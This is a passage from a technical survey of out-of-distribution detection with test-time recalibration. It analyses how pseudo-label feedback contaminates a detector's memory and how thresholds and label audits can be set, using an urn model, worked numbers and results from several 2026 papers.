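Published score distributions do not settle whether the gains lie at the boundary, because they often show the easier cases. Wu and colleagues illustrate the reduced overlap with iNaturalist, and Ye and colleagues with SUN, both far-OOD datasets. The missing measurement is the AUROC, before and after recalibration, on inputs whose initial scores fell in the band of plausible thresholds. Anyone with the true labels and both sets of scores could compute it without a new experiment.

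## How recalibration goes wrong and how to notice

A detector that learns from its own pseudo-labels can turn one mistake into many. Suppose a blurred photograph of a known moth gets a high score, and the detector stores it in memory as OOD. Other blurred photographs of known moths resemble it, so their scores rise. If the detector uses these raised scores to decide what to store next, it stores some of those photographs too, which raises the scores of still more.

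Only some methods have this feedback loop. AdaODD chooses new entries by the recalibrated score and AUTO by the latest weights, so an earlier mistake can influence later choices. OODD's queue ranks inputs by the initial score, as Yang and colleagues define it, and BaCa and DCAC also use the frozen model to choose entries. A wrong entry in one of these memories still distorts the scores of similar inputs, but it does not make them more likely to be added.

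### Contamination from batch to batch

Suppose a memory has 100 places, and each batch replaces 50 randomly chosen entries. If ρ is the contamination before the batch, let the share of new entries with a wrong pseudo-label be

q = a + bρ

Here a is the share of mistakes the detector would make with a clean memory, and b is the strength of the feedback. After the batch, contamination is halfway between ρ and q. The table starts at 20% contamination and uses a = 0.05.

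| Feedback | After 1 batch | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.4 | 16.5% | 10.3% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| b = 0.95 | 22.0% | 29.5% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 100% |
| b = 1.2 | 24.5% | 47.5% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |

Each wrong entry causes, on average, b more wrong entries while it is in the memory. With b = 0.4, 100 wrong entries lead to 40 more, then 16, then about 6, and the chain dies out. With b = 1.2, each generation is larger than the last until almost every entry is wrong. With b = 0.95, each chain shrinks, but so slowly that the steady supply of new wrong entries still pushes contamination up to 100%.

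### The memory as an urn

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, develops a theory of this loop by treating the memory as a Pólya urn. In the classic version, someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another ball of the same colour, so early draws influence later ones. If a growing memory holds n entries after a batch, s of them new, its contamination changes by

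ρ_new − ρ = (s/n) · [q(ρ) − ρ + noise]

Contamination rises where q(ρ) is greater than ρ and falls where q(ρ) is smaller. As the memory grows, each batch has less effect and the noise averages out. Balachandran proves that contamination then settles at a level where q(ρ) = ρ. For the straight line above, that level is a/(1 − b). If b is at least 1 or this ratio exceeds 1, the level is 100%. Balachandran calls b a reproduction number, like the number of people one patient infects, and its critical value is 1.

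If q follows an S-shaped curve instead, the memory can have two stable levels. A small drop in the stream's share of OOD inputs could then switch the memory from mostly right to mostly wrong, and restoring the old share alone would not reverse this. Balachandran's experiments did not test for this jump, and the measured curves were nearly straight.

The experiments cover 96 settings, each pairing an encoder with ID and OOD datasets of images, text or documents. The streams contained 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% OOD inputs, either in random order or in bursts. Balachandran tested simplified versions of OODD and AdaODD that store a fixed share of every batch and discard the oldest entries first, so the results do not apply directly to OODD's own priority queue.

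In bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, the OOD memory ended up more than 90% contaminated. The detector's AUROC averaged 16.3 points lower with the memory than without it, and 11.4 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds. With 1% OOD inputs in bursts, the memory made detection worse in all 96 settings.

A smaller quota reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a test on 12 settings, storing 5% of each batch lowered AUROC by 8.2 points, and storing half lowered it by 36.7.

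### Quota or feedback?

The best-fitting line over all 4.3 million stored inputs had a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which predicts a contamination of about 91%. The value of b stayed below 1 in every setting. But the overall line combines streams with different OOD shares, and fitting each share separately gives different results.

| OOD share of the stream | a | b | Predicted contamination | Wrong entries with a perfect detector |
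|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% | 91% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% | 55% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% | 0% |

The last column shows the values calculated for a detector that makes no ranking mistakes but must store seven inputs from every randomly mixed batch of 64. When 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch contains 0.64 OOD inputs on average, so about 91% of the new entries must be ID. The measured values of a are close to those in this column.

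The collapse at 1% therefore comes almost entirely from the quota rather than from feedback, as Balachandran acknowledges. Feedback has a larger effect in a stream with 50% OOD inputs, where it multiplies the initial mistakes by ten, though only from 2% to 20%, so the term "self-poisoning" describes that stream better than the one that collapses.

Even the measured feedback may be too high, because a long run of ID inputs both raises contamination and produces wrong new entries, whether or not one causes the other. A more direct test would be to plant wrong entries in a memory and count the mistakes that follow.

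Balachandran also defines a critical OOD share, the lowest share at which predicted contamination reaches 50%. The predicted value was within a factor of about three of the observed value in all 96 settings. This is a weak test because contamination is worst when OOD inputs are rarest, so both values will usually be 1%, the smallest share in the experiments. The share above which most entries are right is more useful to someone running a detector. According to the table, it is between 10% and 50%.

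### A gate for the memory

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, never consults the memory when it chooses new entries. It compares each input with a frozen reserve of m ID inputs:

1. It computes p, which is 1 plus the number of reserve inputs with an initial score at least as high, divided by m + 1.
2. It converts p into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9), which is large when few reserve inputs score as high.
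3. It sorts the K inputs in the batch by e and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least K/(δk). It then stores the top k inputs, or none if no k qualifies.

With δ = 0.1, the expected share of wrong entries among those stored from a batch is at most 10%. This bound alone does not keep the share of wrong entries in the whole memory below 10%. If a gate stores nothing from nine batches and one ID input from the tenth, every entry in the memory is wrong, but the average share per batch is still 10% because batches with no entries count as zero.

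WARDEN avoids this because it also requires each stored input to have an e of at least 10, and only about 0.6% of ID inputs reach that. Balachandran derives a limit of 0.62 wrong entries per batch on average for a reserve of 1,500 and batches of 64. The limit holds whatever the memory already contains, for 95% of possible reserves.

The maximum contamination depends on how many inputs the gate stores, as well as on the limit on wrong entries. With the same limit on wrong entries, contamination can reach at most about 6% if the gate stores ten inputs per batch, but 62% if it stores one.

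The gate also has difficulty storing isolated OOD inputs. With a reserve of 1,500, p cannot fall below 1/1,501, so e cannot exceed 72. To store k inputs from a batch of 64, the gate needs the k-th largest e to be at least 640/k, so k must be at least 9. It therefore stores nothing until nine inputs in the same batch outscore nearly the entire reserve. Storing a lone unknown moth would require a reserve of about 17,000 ID photographs.

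In the main experiments, contamination never exceeded 11.1%. On average, WARDEN flagged 5.6% of ID inputs as OOD, below its 10% limit. Its AUROC never fell below that of the frozen detector, but only because WARDEN ranks inputs by the initial score. The memory only feeds a second alarm, which added nothing to the median detection rate. Splitting the allowance for false alarms between the two alarms reduced the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points compared with using the initial score alone.

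These results show that the gate keeps a memory clean, but they don't show that a clean memory improves detection. Balachandran found that even clean OOD memories made the ranking worse. This conflicts with OODD's far-OOD gains, perhaps because Balachandran first rescaled the features to remove correlations, or because the simplified memory works differently.

The guarantees assume that ID inputs in the stream follow the same distribution as the reserve. Balachandran ensured this by taking the reserve from the test data, but a new deployment may have only training data. The urn model also reduces the memory to one number and doesn't account for whether the wrong entries resemble each other. The paper has a single author and its code is not yet public, so independent replication would be valuable.

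### Why RTTAD did not collapse

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about anomaly detection in tables, where each input is a row of measurements. Their method, RTTAD, trains a network to reconstruct partly masked normal rows and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. At test time, it selects rows with confident pseudo-labels and trains the network to reconstruct presumed normal rows better and presumed anomalies worse. It also pulls the features of presumed normal rows towards their three nearest known normal neighbours and pushes those of presumed anomalies away. It repeats this process on the same test set.

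Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels over the first four rounds on four datasets. On fetal heart monitoring data, 59% of the presumed anomalies were real in the first round, then 52%, 24% and 67% in the next three. The errors fluctuated but did not build up. On handwritten digits, only 7% of the presumed anomalies were real in the first round and none in the next three, yet adaptation still raised AUROC from 41.4% to 73.1%.

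Four rounds are too few to rule out slow growth in contamination. In the earlier example with b = 0.95, it rises by less than ten percentage points in five batches. The digits may not be harmless either, since removing any one of three parts of RTTAD raised AUROC on them, to as much as 94.7%. The strongest filter meant to remove wrong pseudo-labels raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 63.9% to 66.3% but lowered AUROC from 84.1% to 82.9%.

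The two studies also differ in how mistakes can spread. RTTAD relabels the same rows in each round, so it can correct earlier labels, and the share of anomalies stays constant. It selects rows by confidence, so it has no quota to fill when anomalies are scarce. It also learns largely from rows it presumes are normal, and in every round at least 74% of those actually were. Presumed ID inputs were also safer to learn from in Balachandran's bursty streams, where a memory of them lost only 2.6 points of AUROC, compared with 16.3 for the OOD memory.

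RTTAD also keeps verified normal rows as a reference. Its average AUROC across 15 datasets was 84.1%, compared with 78.3% without adaptation. AUROC fell to 65.9% when Huang and colleagues let the network adapt without retaining the normal patterns it had learned, and to 64.3% when they removed the step that moves features relative to known normal rows. Removing either safeguard made adaptation 12 to 14 points worse than no adaptation, a loss similar in size to Balachandran's.

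An operator can detect a growing feedback loop by keeping a few hundred verified ID inputs out of the memory and rescoring them after every batch. Their initial scores stay fixed, so a steady rise in their recalibrated scores suggests that the OOD memory is filling with ID-like entries. The best protection is to choose memory entries by their initial scores, set no quota, and keep some other verified ID entries in memory permanently.

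### Streams with almost no OOD inputs

A forest camera may record only known moths for weeks. A quota then fills the memory with known moths, and so does any queue that accepts every input until it is full. A fixed threshold helps only a little, because it still admits the 5% of known moths that score above it.

Yang and colleagues compared starting entries on a shuffled stream, which does not test this case because its few OOD images were spread evenly among the ID ones.

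Filling the OOD memory with known moths may not increase the number of alarms. In Balachandran's experiments, the detector with a contaminated OOD memory and a fixed threshold flagged almost nothing, and it ranked inputs much worse than before. An operator who watches only the number of alarms could conclude that the stream contains few OOD inputs.

A more useful check is to count how many *initial* scores exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the stream contains 10,100 inputs. If all of them are ID, about 505 should exceed the threshold, give or take 22. If 100 of them are OOD, the count should be about 564, using the two normal distributions from the earlier example. A count close to 505 means that most candidates for the OOD memory are probably ID.

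While the count stays that low, the detector should use the initial score alone and store only extreme inputs.

### Sorted streams

Real inputs rarely arrive in random order. Moths have seasons, and a faulty camera can produce thousands of similar pictures in a row.

How much the order of inputs matters depends on the eviction rule. If a memory of 512 entries stores seven inputs from each batch of 64 and evicts the oldest, its entire contents are replaced in 74 batches. About 4,700 known moths in a row would then remove every unknown moth from the memory. A priority queue that starts empty ends with the same entries in any order, because it always keeps the inputs with the highest initial scores. But each recalibrated score depends on which inputs have arrived by then.

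Randomly shuffled benchmarks hide how much a detector depends on the order of its test samples. Replaying a recorded stream in its original order, in random order and with each group in one block reveals this dependence. If the results differ widely, the shuffled result is a poor guide to deployment. Reserving part of the memory for older entries and limiting how many can come from the same hour or day makes the detector less dependent on order.

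### New kinds of OOD data

A memory can also contain correct entries that are no longer useful. The table gives the full results (FPR95, in percent) of the test in which Yang and colleagues reordered textures, scenes (Places365) and house numbers (SVHN).

| OOD dataset | Arrives first | Arrives second | Arrives third | Without OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.33 | 42.40 | 45.42 | 53.56 |
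| Places365 | 50.60 | 53.61 | 58.63 | 60.70 |
| SVHN | 8.12 | 17.76 | 18.68 | 51.75 |

OODD improved detection in every case, but most of the gain on Places365 disappeared when that dataset came last. FPR95 fell by 10.1 points when Places365 came first but by only 2.1 when it followed the house numbers and textures. The house numbers kept about three quarters of their improvement even when they came last.

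The average over the three datasets shows little of this, varying only from 35.87% to 37.93% between orders. Each dataset also appeared only once in each position, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of arriving late from the effect of the particular datasets before it.

The difference between Places365 and SVHN may come from the queue's admission rule. Places365 scenes had the highest FPR95 without OODD, so many of them have ID-like initial scores and cannot displace the more extreme entries already in the queue. SVHN house numbers are so alike that a few entries are enough.

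The detector can record when each stored entry last closely matched a new input. If many old entries have stopped matching anything and new candidates resemble no stored entry, the OOD data has probably changed. Removing the unused entries makes room for the new kind of data, and archiving them lets the detector restore them quickly if last June's unknown moth reappears.

### When the known data changes

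The ID data can change as well. Suppose a new lens makes every known moth look slightly different. Many receive high scores and enter the OOD memory, which then raises the scores of other known moths photographed through the same lens.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how hard it is to sort such inputs. They applied the same types of corruption, such as snow, to ID and OOD images at the highest of five levels. Even with the best threshold, chosen using the true labels, the better of the entropy and energy scores sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100, 61% on Tiny ImageNet and 67% on ImageNet. A memory that accepted all of these pseudo-labels would contain many wrong entries from the start.

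The methods that Zhao and colleagues study update the classifier and keep no memory of OOD samples, but they depend on the same pseudo-labels. They train the classifier to be more confident about presumed ID images and less confident about presumed OOD ones. When a pseudo-label is wrong, the update raises confidence on an OOD image or lowers it on an ID image, which can damage both classification and detection.

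A second conflict arises even when the labels are right. The logit for a class is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of that class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the last layer stays fixed, training can raise confidence by lengthening the feature vectors, but Zhao and colleagues found that this lengthened them for all inputs, including OOD ones. Their method, ROSETTA, instead turns presumed ID features towards the average direction of their class and shrinks presumed OOD features.

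The next table shows the effect of adding the shrinking step to ROSETTA's other parts. ROSETTA extends TENT and EATA, two earlier methods for adapting a classifier at test time. All figures are percentages.

| Starting method and ID dataset | ID accuracy | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TENT, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 85.66 → 84.34 | 85.63 → 93.75 |
| TENT, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 60.88 → 59.20 | 85.97 → 91.80 |
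| EATA, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 86.54 → 85.42 | 87.79 → 97.53 |
| EATA, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 62.42 → 61.76 | 88.05 → 94.61 |

Detection improved by six to ten points, but classification got worse by 0.7 to 1.7 points in every row of the table. Zhao and colleagues report that ROSETTA keeps its accuracy as they increase the weight of the OOD training, while two competing methods lose accuracy. Based on the table, ROSETTA seems to reduce the trade-off without removing it. On corrupted ImageNet, detection remained poor, with an AUROC of at most 60.4% and an FPR95 of at least 93.5%.

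A theorem by Balachandran shows that better methods for unlabelled data cannot fully solve this problem. For example, two forests might each have a detector that may flag at most 10% of known moths. In one forest, all the moths are known, but their scores have drifted upwards. In the other, the known moths have not changed, but 5% of the stream is unknown moths whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the highest-scoring tenth of known moths. The drift can make the two streams' score distributions identical.

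A detector without labels must behave the same way in both forests. If α is the allowed share of false alarms and π is the share of unknown moths, then a detector that respects the limit in the first forest can catch at most this share of the unknown moths in the second:

α / [π + α(1 − π)]

With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 69%. A detector with labels could catch all of them while still flagging only 10% of known moths.

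Drift also affected Balachandran's experiments, where detectors with thresholds set on training data flagged 19.4% of ID test inputs instead of the intended 10%. Correcting for a change in the average feature values did not help, because their spread had changed.

A sudden rise in rejections across many predicted species, starting on the day of the lens change, suggests that the ID data has shifted. A new species is more likely to raise rejections only among photographs predicted to be the few known species it resembles. Neither pattern is proof, so the operator should stop updating the memory and have someone label a sample of the rejected photographs. If most show known species, the operator should update the ID features, the reserve and the threshold using new examples from the new lens, and restore the memory from a copy saved before the change.

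### Deliberate corruption

Anyone who controls part of the stream can influence what the detector stores, and so how it scores other people's inputs. This may cause false alarms on familiar inputs or missed OOD inputs. The damage can continue after the hostile inputs stop, because the detector keeps using the samples it stored.

WARDEN's guarantees still hold if an attacker chooses the OOD inputs, provided that the attacker cannot alter the ID inputs or the reserve. When Balachandran tested this with simulated hostile inputs, the average false alarm rate stayed below 6% and the gate kept contamination of the memory below 1%, but the share of OOD inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Without the gate, the memory was 91% contaminated with or without the attack. Balachandran did not test WARDEN against stronger attacks.

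Possible warning signs are an unusual number of entries from one account or device, or a sudden change in the scores of the verified ID inputs after one source becomes active. Recording the source of every entry lets an operator limit how many each source can contribute and, if necessary, remove all the entries from one source at once. For AUTO and other methods that change the weights, the operator also needs to save copies of the model regularly.

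## Setting the threshold and deciding whether to use recalibration

In the earlier OODD example, adding the similarity to the OOD memory moved an ordinary known moth's score from −0.70 to −0.25. Suppose the operator had set the threshold at −0.60 because 95% of known moths scored below that while the memory was empty. That threshold would now reject this moth and nearly every other known moth.

A single reset does not solve this, because the scores keep shifting as the memory fills. OODD uses the fifth-highest similarity to a stored entry, which is usually larger when there are more entries. Suppose a known moth's similarities to the stored entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.08. The fifth-highest is about 0.41 with 50 entries, 0.49 with 500 and 0.53 with 2,048. The moth's score rises by 0.12 although neither the moth nor the encoder has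 changed.

RTL can cause the opposite error. Its regression averages out unusual scores, so the scores of known inputs become less spread out. A threshold set in the upper tail of the original scores then accepts more than 95% of known inputs, and more OOD inputs as well.

### Resetting the threshold on held-out ID data

The remedy needs a set of verified ID inputs that the operator keeps out of the training data and out of every memory:

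1. After each memory update, freeze the memory.
2. Score the n held-out inputs against it, exactly as the detector would score new ones.
3. Sort the scores from low to high, and set τ to the score at position ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉.
4. Score the next batch against the frozen memory and apply τ. Only then update the memory and start again.

With 1,000 held-out inputs, τ is the 951st score. A new ID input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among them, so the detector accepts it with a probability of at least 951/1,001, or 95.0%. This reasoning, known as conformal prediction, requires new ID inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones and the same fixed function to score both. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) therefore notes that calibration scores from earlier training epochs give no formal guarantee, and that only scores recomputed with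 the finished model do.

DCAC breaks the second requirement because a new image, unlike a held-out one, can match its own stored copy. Scoring each batch before storing anything from it avoids the problem. An operator who also uses verified inputs to decide what enters the memory, as WARDEN does, should choose the threshold using different verified inputs.

Resetting the threshold takes little computation with OODD. The held-out inputs' similarities to the training data never change, so the detector can store them and recompute only the similarities to the OOD memory. For 1,000 held-out images and ImageNet-1K, this takes about as many multiplications as scoring three or four new photographs. AUTO needs more computation because it changes the network's weights, so every held-out image has to pass through the network again.

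Resetting the threshold controls only the false alarm rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which tests whether an input's latent variables look like independent normal noise, notes that ID data is enough to choose a false alarm rate, and that a poor model of the ID data leads to more missed OOD inputs without raising that rate. A contaminated memory has the same effect, because it raises the scores of known moths, the reset raises τ to match, and more unknown moths pass. The operator should therefore record τ after every reset and investigate a long rise that the size of the memory does not explain.

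### One threshold or several

A threshold that accepts 95% of all ID inputs may still reject most inputs of a rare class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that in tissue images, a threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. Its method instead sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, at a chosen percentile of the scores of ID samples that the classifier assigns to that class.

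Separate thresholds for each class need more data. The position in step 3 exists only if a class has at least 19 held-out inputs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. Species with fewer held-out photographs have to share a threshold with similar species. A class with widely spread scores also gets a high threshold, which lets in more of the unknown species that resemble it.

Another shortcut is to standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) computes both from the scores of about 100 ID reference images from each new domain, so that one threshold can serve every domain. This corrects the position and width of the ID scores but not the shape of their tail, which determines how many ID inputs lie above a threshold. It also cannot improve the ranking within a domain. The paper's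 method averaged an AUROC of 93.7% over twelve pairs of datasets but reached only 54.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, where no threshold would work well.

### Thresholds from the unlabelled stream

Some methods set the threshold from the test scores themselves, without held-out data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, do so for CLIP. Their method, DDE, assumes that the scores form two separate peaks, one for ID and one for OOD images. It tries different values of τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of variances within the two groups:

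minimise over τ: Var(scores ≤ τ) + Var(scores > τ)

The closely related Otsu rule, which comes from image processing, weights each variance by its group's share of the inputs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies it to each test batch separately. This is risky when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is OOD, more than half of all batches of 64 contain no OOD inputs.

A stream threshold can also be a percentile of all test scores. *When Normality Shifts: Multi-Level WavLM Modeling for Open-World Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested this with a target of 1% false alarms. With no fakes in the stream used to set the threshold, the detector caught 70.7% of fakes, compared with 60.1% for a frozen threshold. When 5% of the stream was fake, it caught only 17.2%. Such a drop is unavoidable, because a rule that flags 1% of the stream can catch at most a fifth of the fakes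 if they make up 5% of it.

A more robust version estimates the ID scores from the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme scores hardly affect. In the speech experiments, this version kept false alarms near 1% until fakes made up more than about 10% of the stream.

The next table compares these rules on the two normal distributions used earlier, with ID scores centred on 0 and OOD scores on 2. Each cell gives the share of ID inputs rejected, then the share of OOD inputs accepted.

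| Threshold rule | 1% of stream OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of held-out ID scores | 5%, 36% | 5%, 36% | 5%, 36% |
| 95th percentile of the stream | 4%, 38% | 1%, 61% | under 0.1%, 90% |
| Median and MAD of the stream | 5%, 37% | 3%, 48% | under 0.1%, 94% |
| Otsu rule | 49%, 2% | 37%, 5% | 16%, 16% |

The Otsu rule works best on a balanced stream, where it finds the threshold with the lowest balanced error. On a stream with few OOD inputs, it splits the ID inputs in half, and DDE's version would do the same on a stream with none. The assumption of two peaks can fail at a high AUROC. These two distributions have an AUROC of 92%, but even an equal mixture of them has a single peak.

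DDE's results are better than the table suggests, probably because its scores are softmax shares, which tend to lie near 0 or 1. In a stream of ImageNet and SUN images, the adaptive threshold raised the harmonic mean of ID accuracy and OOD rejection from 76.82% to 78.00%, nearly matching the best fixed threshold. The mean stayed above 76.8% as the OOD share rose from 10% to 70%. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for lower shares, the hard case. The threshold was less effective near the boundary, rejecting 73% of NINCO images and 62% of SSB-hard images, compared with 96% of SUN images.

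Held-out data is therefore the better basis for a threshold as long as it still represents the ID inputs. Balachandran points out that someone has to review every flagged input, so a detector whose false alarm rate doubles unnoticed is useless in production. If a new lens has just changed the ID data and nobody has labelled any new images, a median-based threshold can limit the false alarms for a while.

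Recalibration will not restore detection. On a shifted dataset, the speech detector's frozen threshold gave 20.2% false alarms instead of 1%. The stream percentile brought that back to about 1%, but the detector then caught only 1.5% of the fakes. A threshold chosen with the true labels did no better, so the problem was how the scores ranked real and fake speech.

### Auditing the boundary with few labels

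Held-out ID data contains no information about how many OOD inputs the detector accepts. A small audit can measure this if the labelled inputs are a random sample from a defined group.

Suppose a biologist labels 60 photographs chosen at random from just inside the accepted side of τ, and 12 show unknown species. The estimate is 20%. The Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, gives the range for an observed share p in n labels:

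[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 12% to 32%.

This 20% differs from the share of unknown moths that the detector misses. For the same two normal distributions, with 10,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, the band between the thresholds that accept 90% and 95% of ID inputs contains 500 ID and about 126 OOD inputs, so 20% of it is OOD. At the 95% threshold, the detector accepts 36% of the OOD inputs, but they make up only 3.7% of all accepted inputs.

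The band's 20% share of unknown moths is still the right basis for deciding whether to lower τ. Rejecting the whole band would mean rejecting four known moths for every unknown one caught, or between 2 and 7.5 given the interval. Lowering τ is worthwhile only if missing one unknown moth is worse than rejecting that many known ones.

A second sample should cover all accepted inputs, including those far from the boundary. If none of 200 randomly chosen accepted photographs is OOD, the upper limit on the OOD share, with 95% confidence, is

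1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

or roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. This may sound reassuring, but in a stream of 10,000 known and 100 unknown moths, a detector that accepted everything would pass the same test 14% of the time. Estimating the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses also requires labels from the rejected side, to find out how many it catches.

The biologist can use the same labels to compare the recalibrated score with the initial one. This takes the fewest labels when they come from photographs on which the two scores disagree. Suppose both thresholds accept 95% of ID inputs, and in one week recalibration newly rejects 150 photographs and newly accepts 150 others. The biologist labels 30 from each group and finds 12 unknown moths among the newly rejected and 3 among the newly accepted. Recalibration caught about 60 unknown moths that the initial score missed and let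 through about 15 that the initial score caught, a net gain of about 45. The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly 14 to 76, so the gain is probably real.

These intervals assume independent labels. Sixty photographs of one resting moth provide little more information than one photograph, so the biologist should label only one from each burst, without seeing its score. Testing τ requires labels that were not used to choose it.

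### CHILD: feeding physicians' labels back into the score

An audit measures the detector's performance without changing the score. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical images, uses human labels to correct the score without additional training. A physician may review up to 5% of the stream.

CHILD applies the Otsu rule to all scores so far to set a boundary τ. It then flags images for review if their scores fall just on the accepted side, between τ − Δ and τ, because accepting an unknown disease as a known one is the most dangerous mistake. The width Δ is the distance from the 99th percentile of past scores to the highest past score, so a single extreme score can widen the interval for a long time.

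The physician gives a diagnosis, and CHILD translates it into ID or OOD according to the diseases the model should know. The features go into a verified ID memory or a verified OOD memory. For each new image, c_ID and c_OOD are the highest cosine similarities to an entry in the two memories, and with the sign converted the corrected score is

S(x) = s(x) + β · [c_OOD − c_ID + H]

Here s is the base score and β is 0.08. H is 0 unless either similarity reaches 0.8. It is then +1 if the OOD similarity is larger and −1 if the ID similarity is larger. For an image with similarities of 0.79 to a confirmed OOD case and 0.54 to a confirmed ID case, the correction adds 0.02 to the score. Raising both similarities by 0.01 increases the correction to 0.10.

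Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on four collections of skin and tissue images, where the unknown images come from disease or tissue categories missing from the training data. With OODD as the base score, average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 81.85% and FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26%. Almost all of the reduction came from two collections:

| Collection | FPR95, OODD | With random reviews | With CHILD's reviews |
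|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 (skin) | 85.37 | 70.02 | 67.74 |
| Skin-40 (skin) | 75.72 | 82.03 | 73.73 |
| NCT-CRC (tissue) | 51.31 | 17.89 | 22.36 |
| BreakHis (tissue) | 78.13 | 80.14 | 77.24 |
| Average | 72.63 | 62.52 | 60.26 |

The middle column shows results for the same correction when the reviewed images are chosen at random. Random selection produces most of the average gain, so verified labels matter more than how the images are chosen, although it made two of the collections worse. Replacing the physician's labels with pseudo-labels left the average at 70.39%, which is strong evidence that wrong labels limit the performance of ordinary recalibration.

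These experiments used the benchmark's labels in place of physician reviews, so the labels were available immediately and included no disagreements between doctors. In a stream with few OOD images, the Otsu boundary would fall in the middle of the ID scores, as the table of threshold rules shows, and the physician would use the review budget on ordinary cases. The reset threshold is a safer reference for such streams.

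The operator can review fewer than 5% of images. On ISIC-4, AUROC was close to its maximum with about 1% reviewed. But CHILD selects which images to review, so the operator cannot use their labels to estimate the error rate of the whole stream. The operator should set aside part of the review budget to audit a random sample.

### Training on synthetic near-boundary outliers

Some of this work can happen before deployment. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate artificial OOD images that resemble ID ones and use them to fine-tune CLIP. Their method, SynOOD, starts with a language model that lists everything in an ID photograph except the main object. For a panda, the list might include bamboo and a railing. An image generator then repaints the photograph from that list, and the energy of the result under a ResNet-50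 steers the next attempt through the loss

L = m + E(x)

where m is a constant. As printed, lowering this loss lowers the energy, which makes the image more ID-like. That may be intended, since the list of background objects has already removed the panda. But m has no effect on the gradient, so nothing in the loss stops the image at the boundary. Only the small number of steps, three, limits how far it moves.

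SynOOD pairs each synthetic image with one of NegLabel's unrelated labels. It trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and separately adjusts the text features of about half of these labels. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, SynOOD reached an AUROC of 77.55%, compared with 75.47% for NegLabel. Several older methods trained on all of ImageNet scored higher, up to 82.16%. Almost all of SynOOD's extra computation happens before deployment, when it generates about 50,000 images and fine-tunes on two graphics cards. At test time, it adds less than 1% to the number of parameters and takes under 2 milliseconds per image.

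The modest near-OOD gain fits how SynOOD makes its outliers. Replacing a moth with bark gives CLIP an example of a forest without a moth, but near-OOD detection requires recognising a different moth on the same bark. The largest improvement was on Places, where FPR95 fell from 35.59% to 12.12%, although that dataset's faulty labels make the result hard to interpret.

Real test images may provide information that synthetic ones lack. DDE also builds on NegLabel, but it keeps the 500 labels that best separate presumed OOD images from presumed ID images in the test stream. Zhu and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 84.52%, compared with 76.92% for NegLabel. That gain is more than three times SynOOD's, though the comparison is rough because SynOOD's near-OOD group includes an additional dataset.

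### TriScore: a fixed score calibrated on ID data

*TriScore* avoids both OOD examples and test-time learning. It combines three measurements from a frozen classifier:

- the energy, after subtracting the average ID logits
- the fragility of the decision, which is high if a small change in the last features would close the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four
- the disagreement between the predictions for the original image, a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence

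*TriScore* uses the mean and standard deviation of each measurement across up to 5,000 ID images to put all three measurements on the same scale. The final score is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the measurement furthest above its usual ID range. If an image's measurements are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 standard deviations above their means, a plain average gives 1.2, while *TriScore* gives about 2.4 if the ID measurements are normally distributed.

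On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, TriScore's AUROC averaged 77.5% over four networks, compared with 75.0% for plain energy. GEN, a simpler score that needs only the class probabilities, averaged 80.3% and beat TriScore on each network. TriScore does better on images altered to fool the classifier, where it had the highest average AUROC on all four networks (62% to 72%), but this advantage does not extend to attackers who know about the detector.

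*TriScore* requires three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 65 seconds, compared with 27 for energy and 380 for nearest-neighbour distance. But its score never drifts on its own, so the operator can set τ once, at the 95th percentile of held-out ID scores, and keep it until the ID data changes.

The FPR95 figures in the paper come from OpenOOD's evaluation code, which uses the reverse convention mentioned earlier and counts rejected ID inputs. The paper's figures for energy on a ResNet-50 average 68.6% on near-OOD data and 38.4% on far-OOD data, almost exactly the values that Yang and colleagues report for ImageNet-1K. The figures for OODD therefore probably follow this convention too. They still measure overlap, but only a local test can show how many OOD inputs pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

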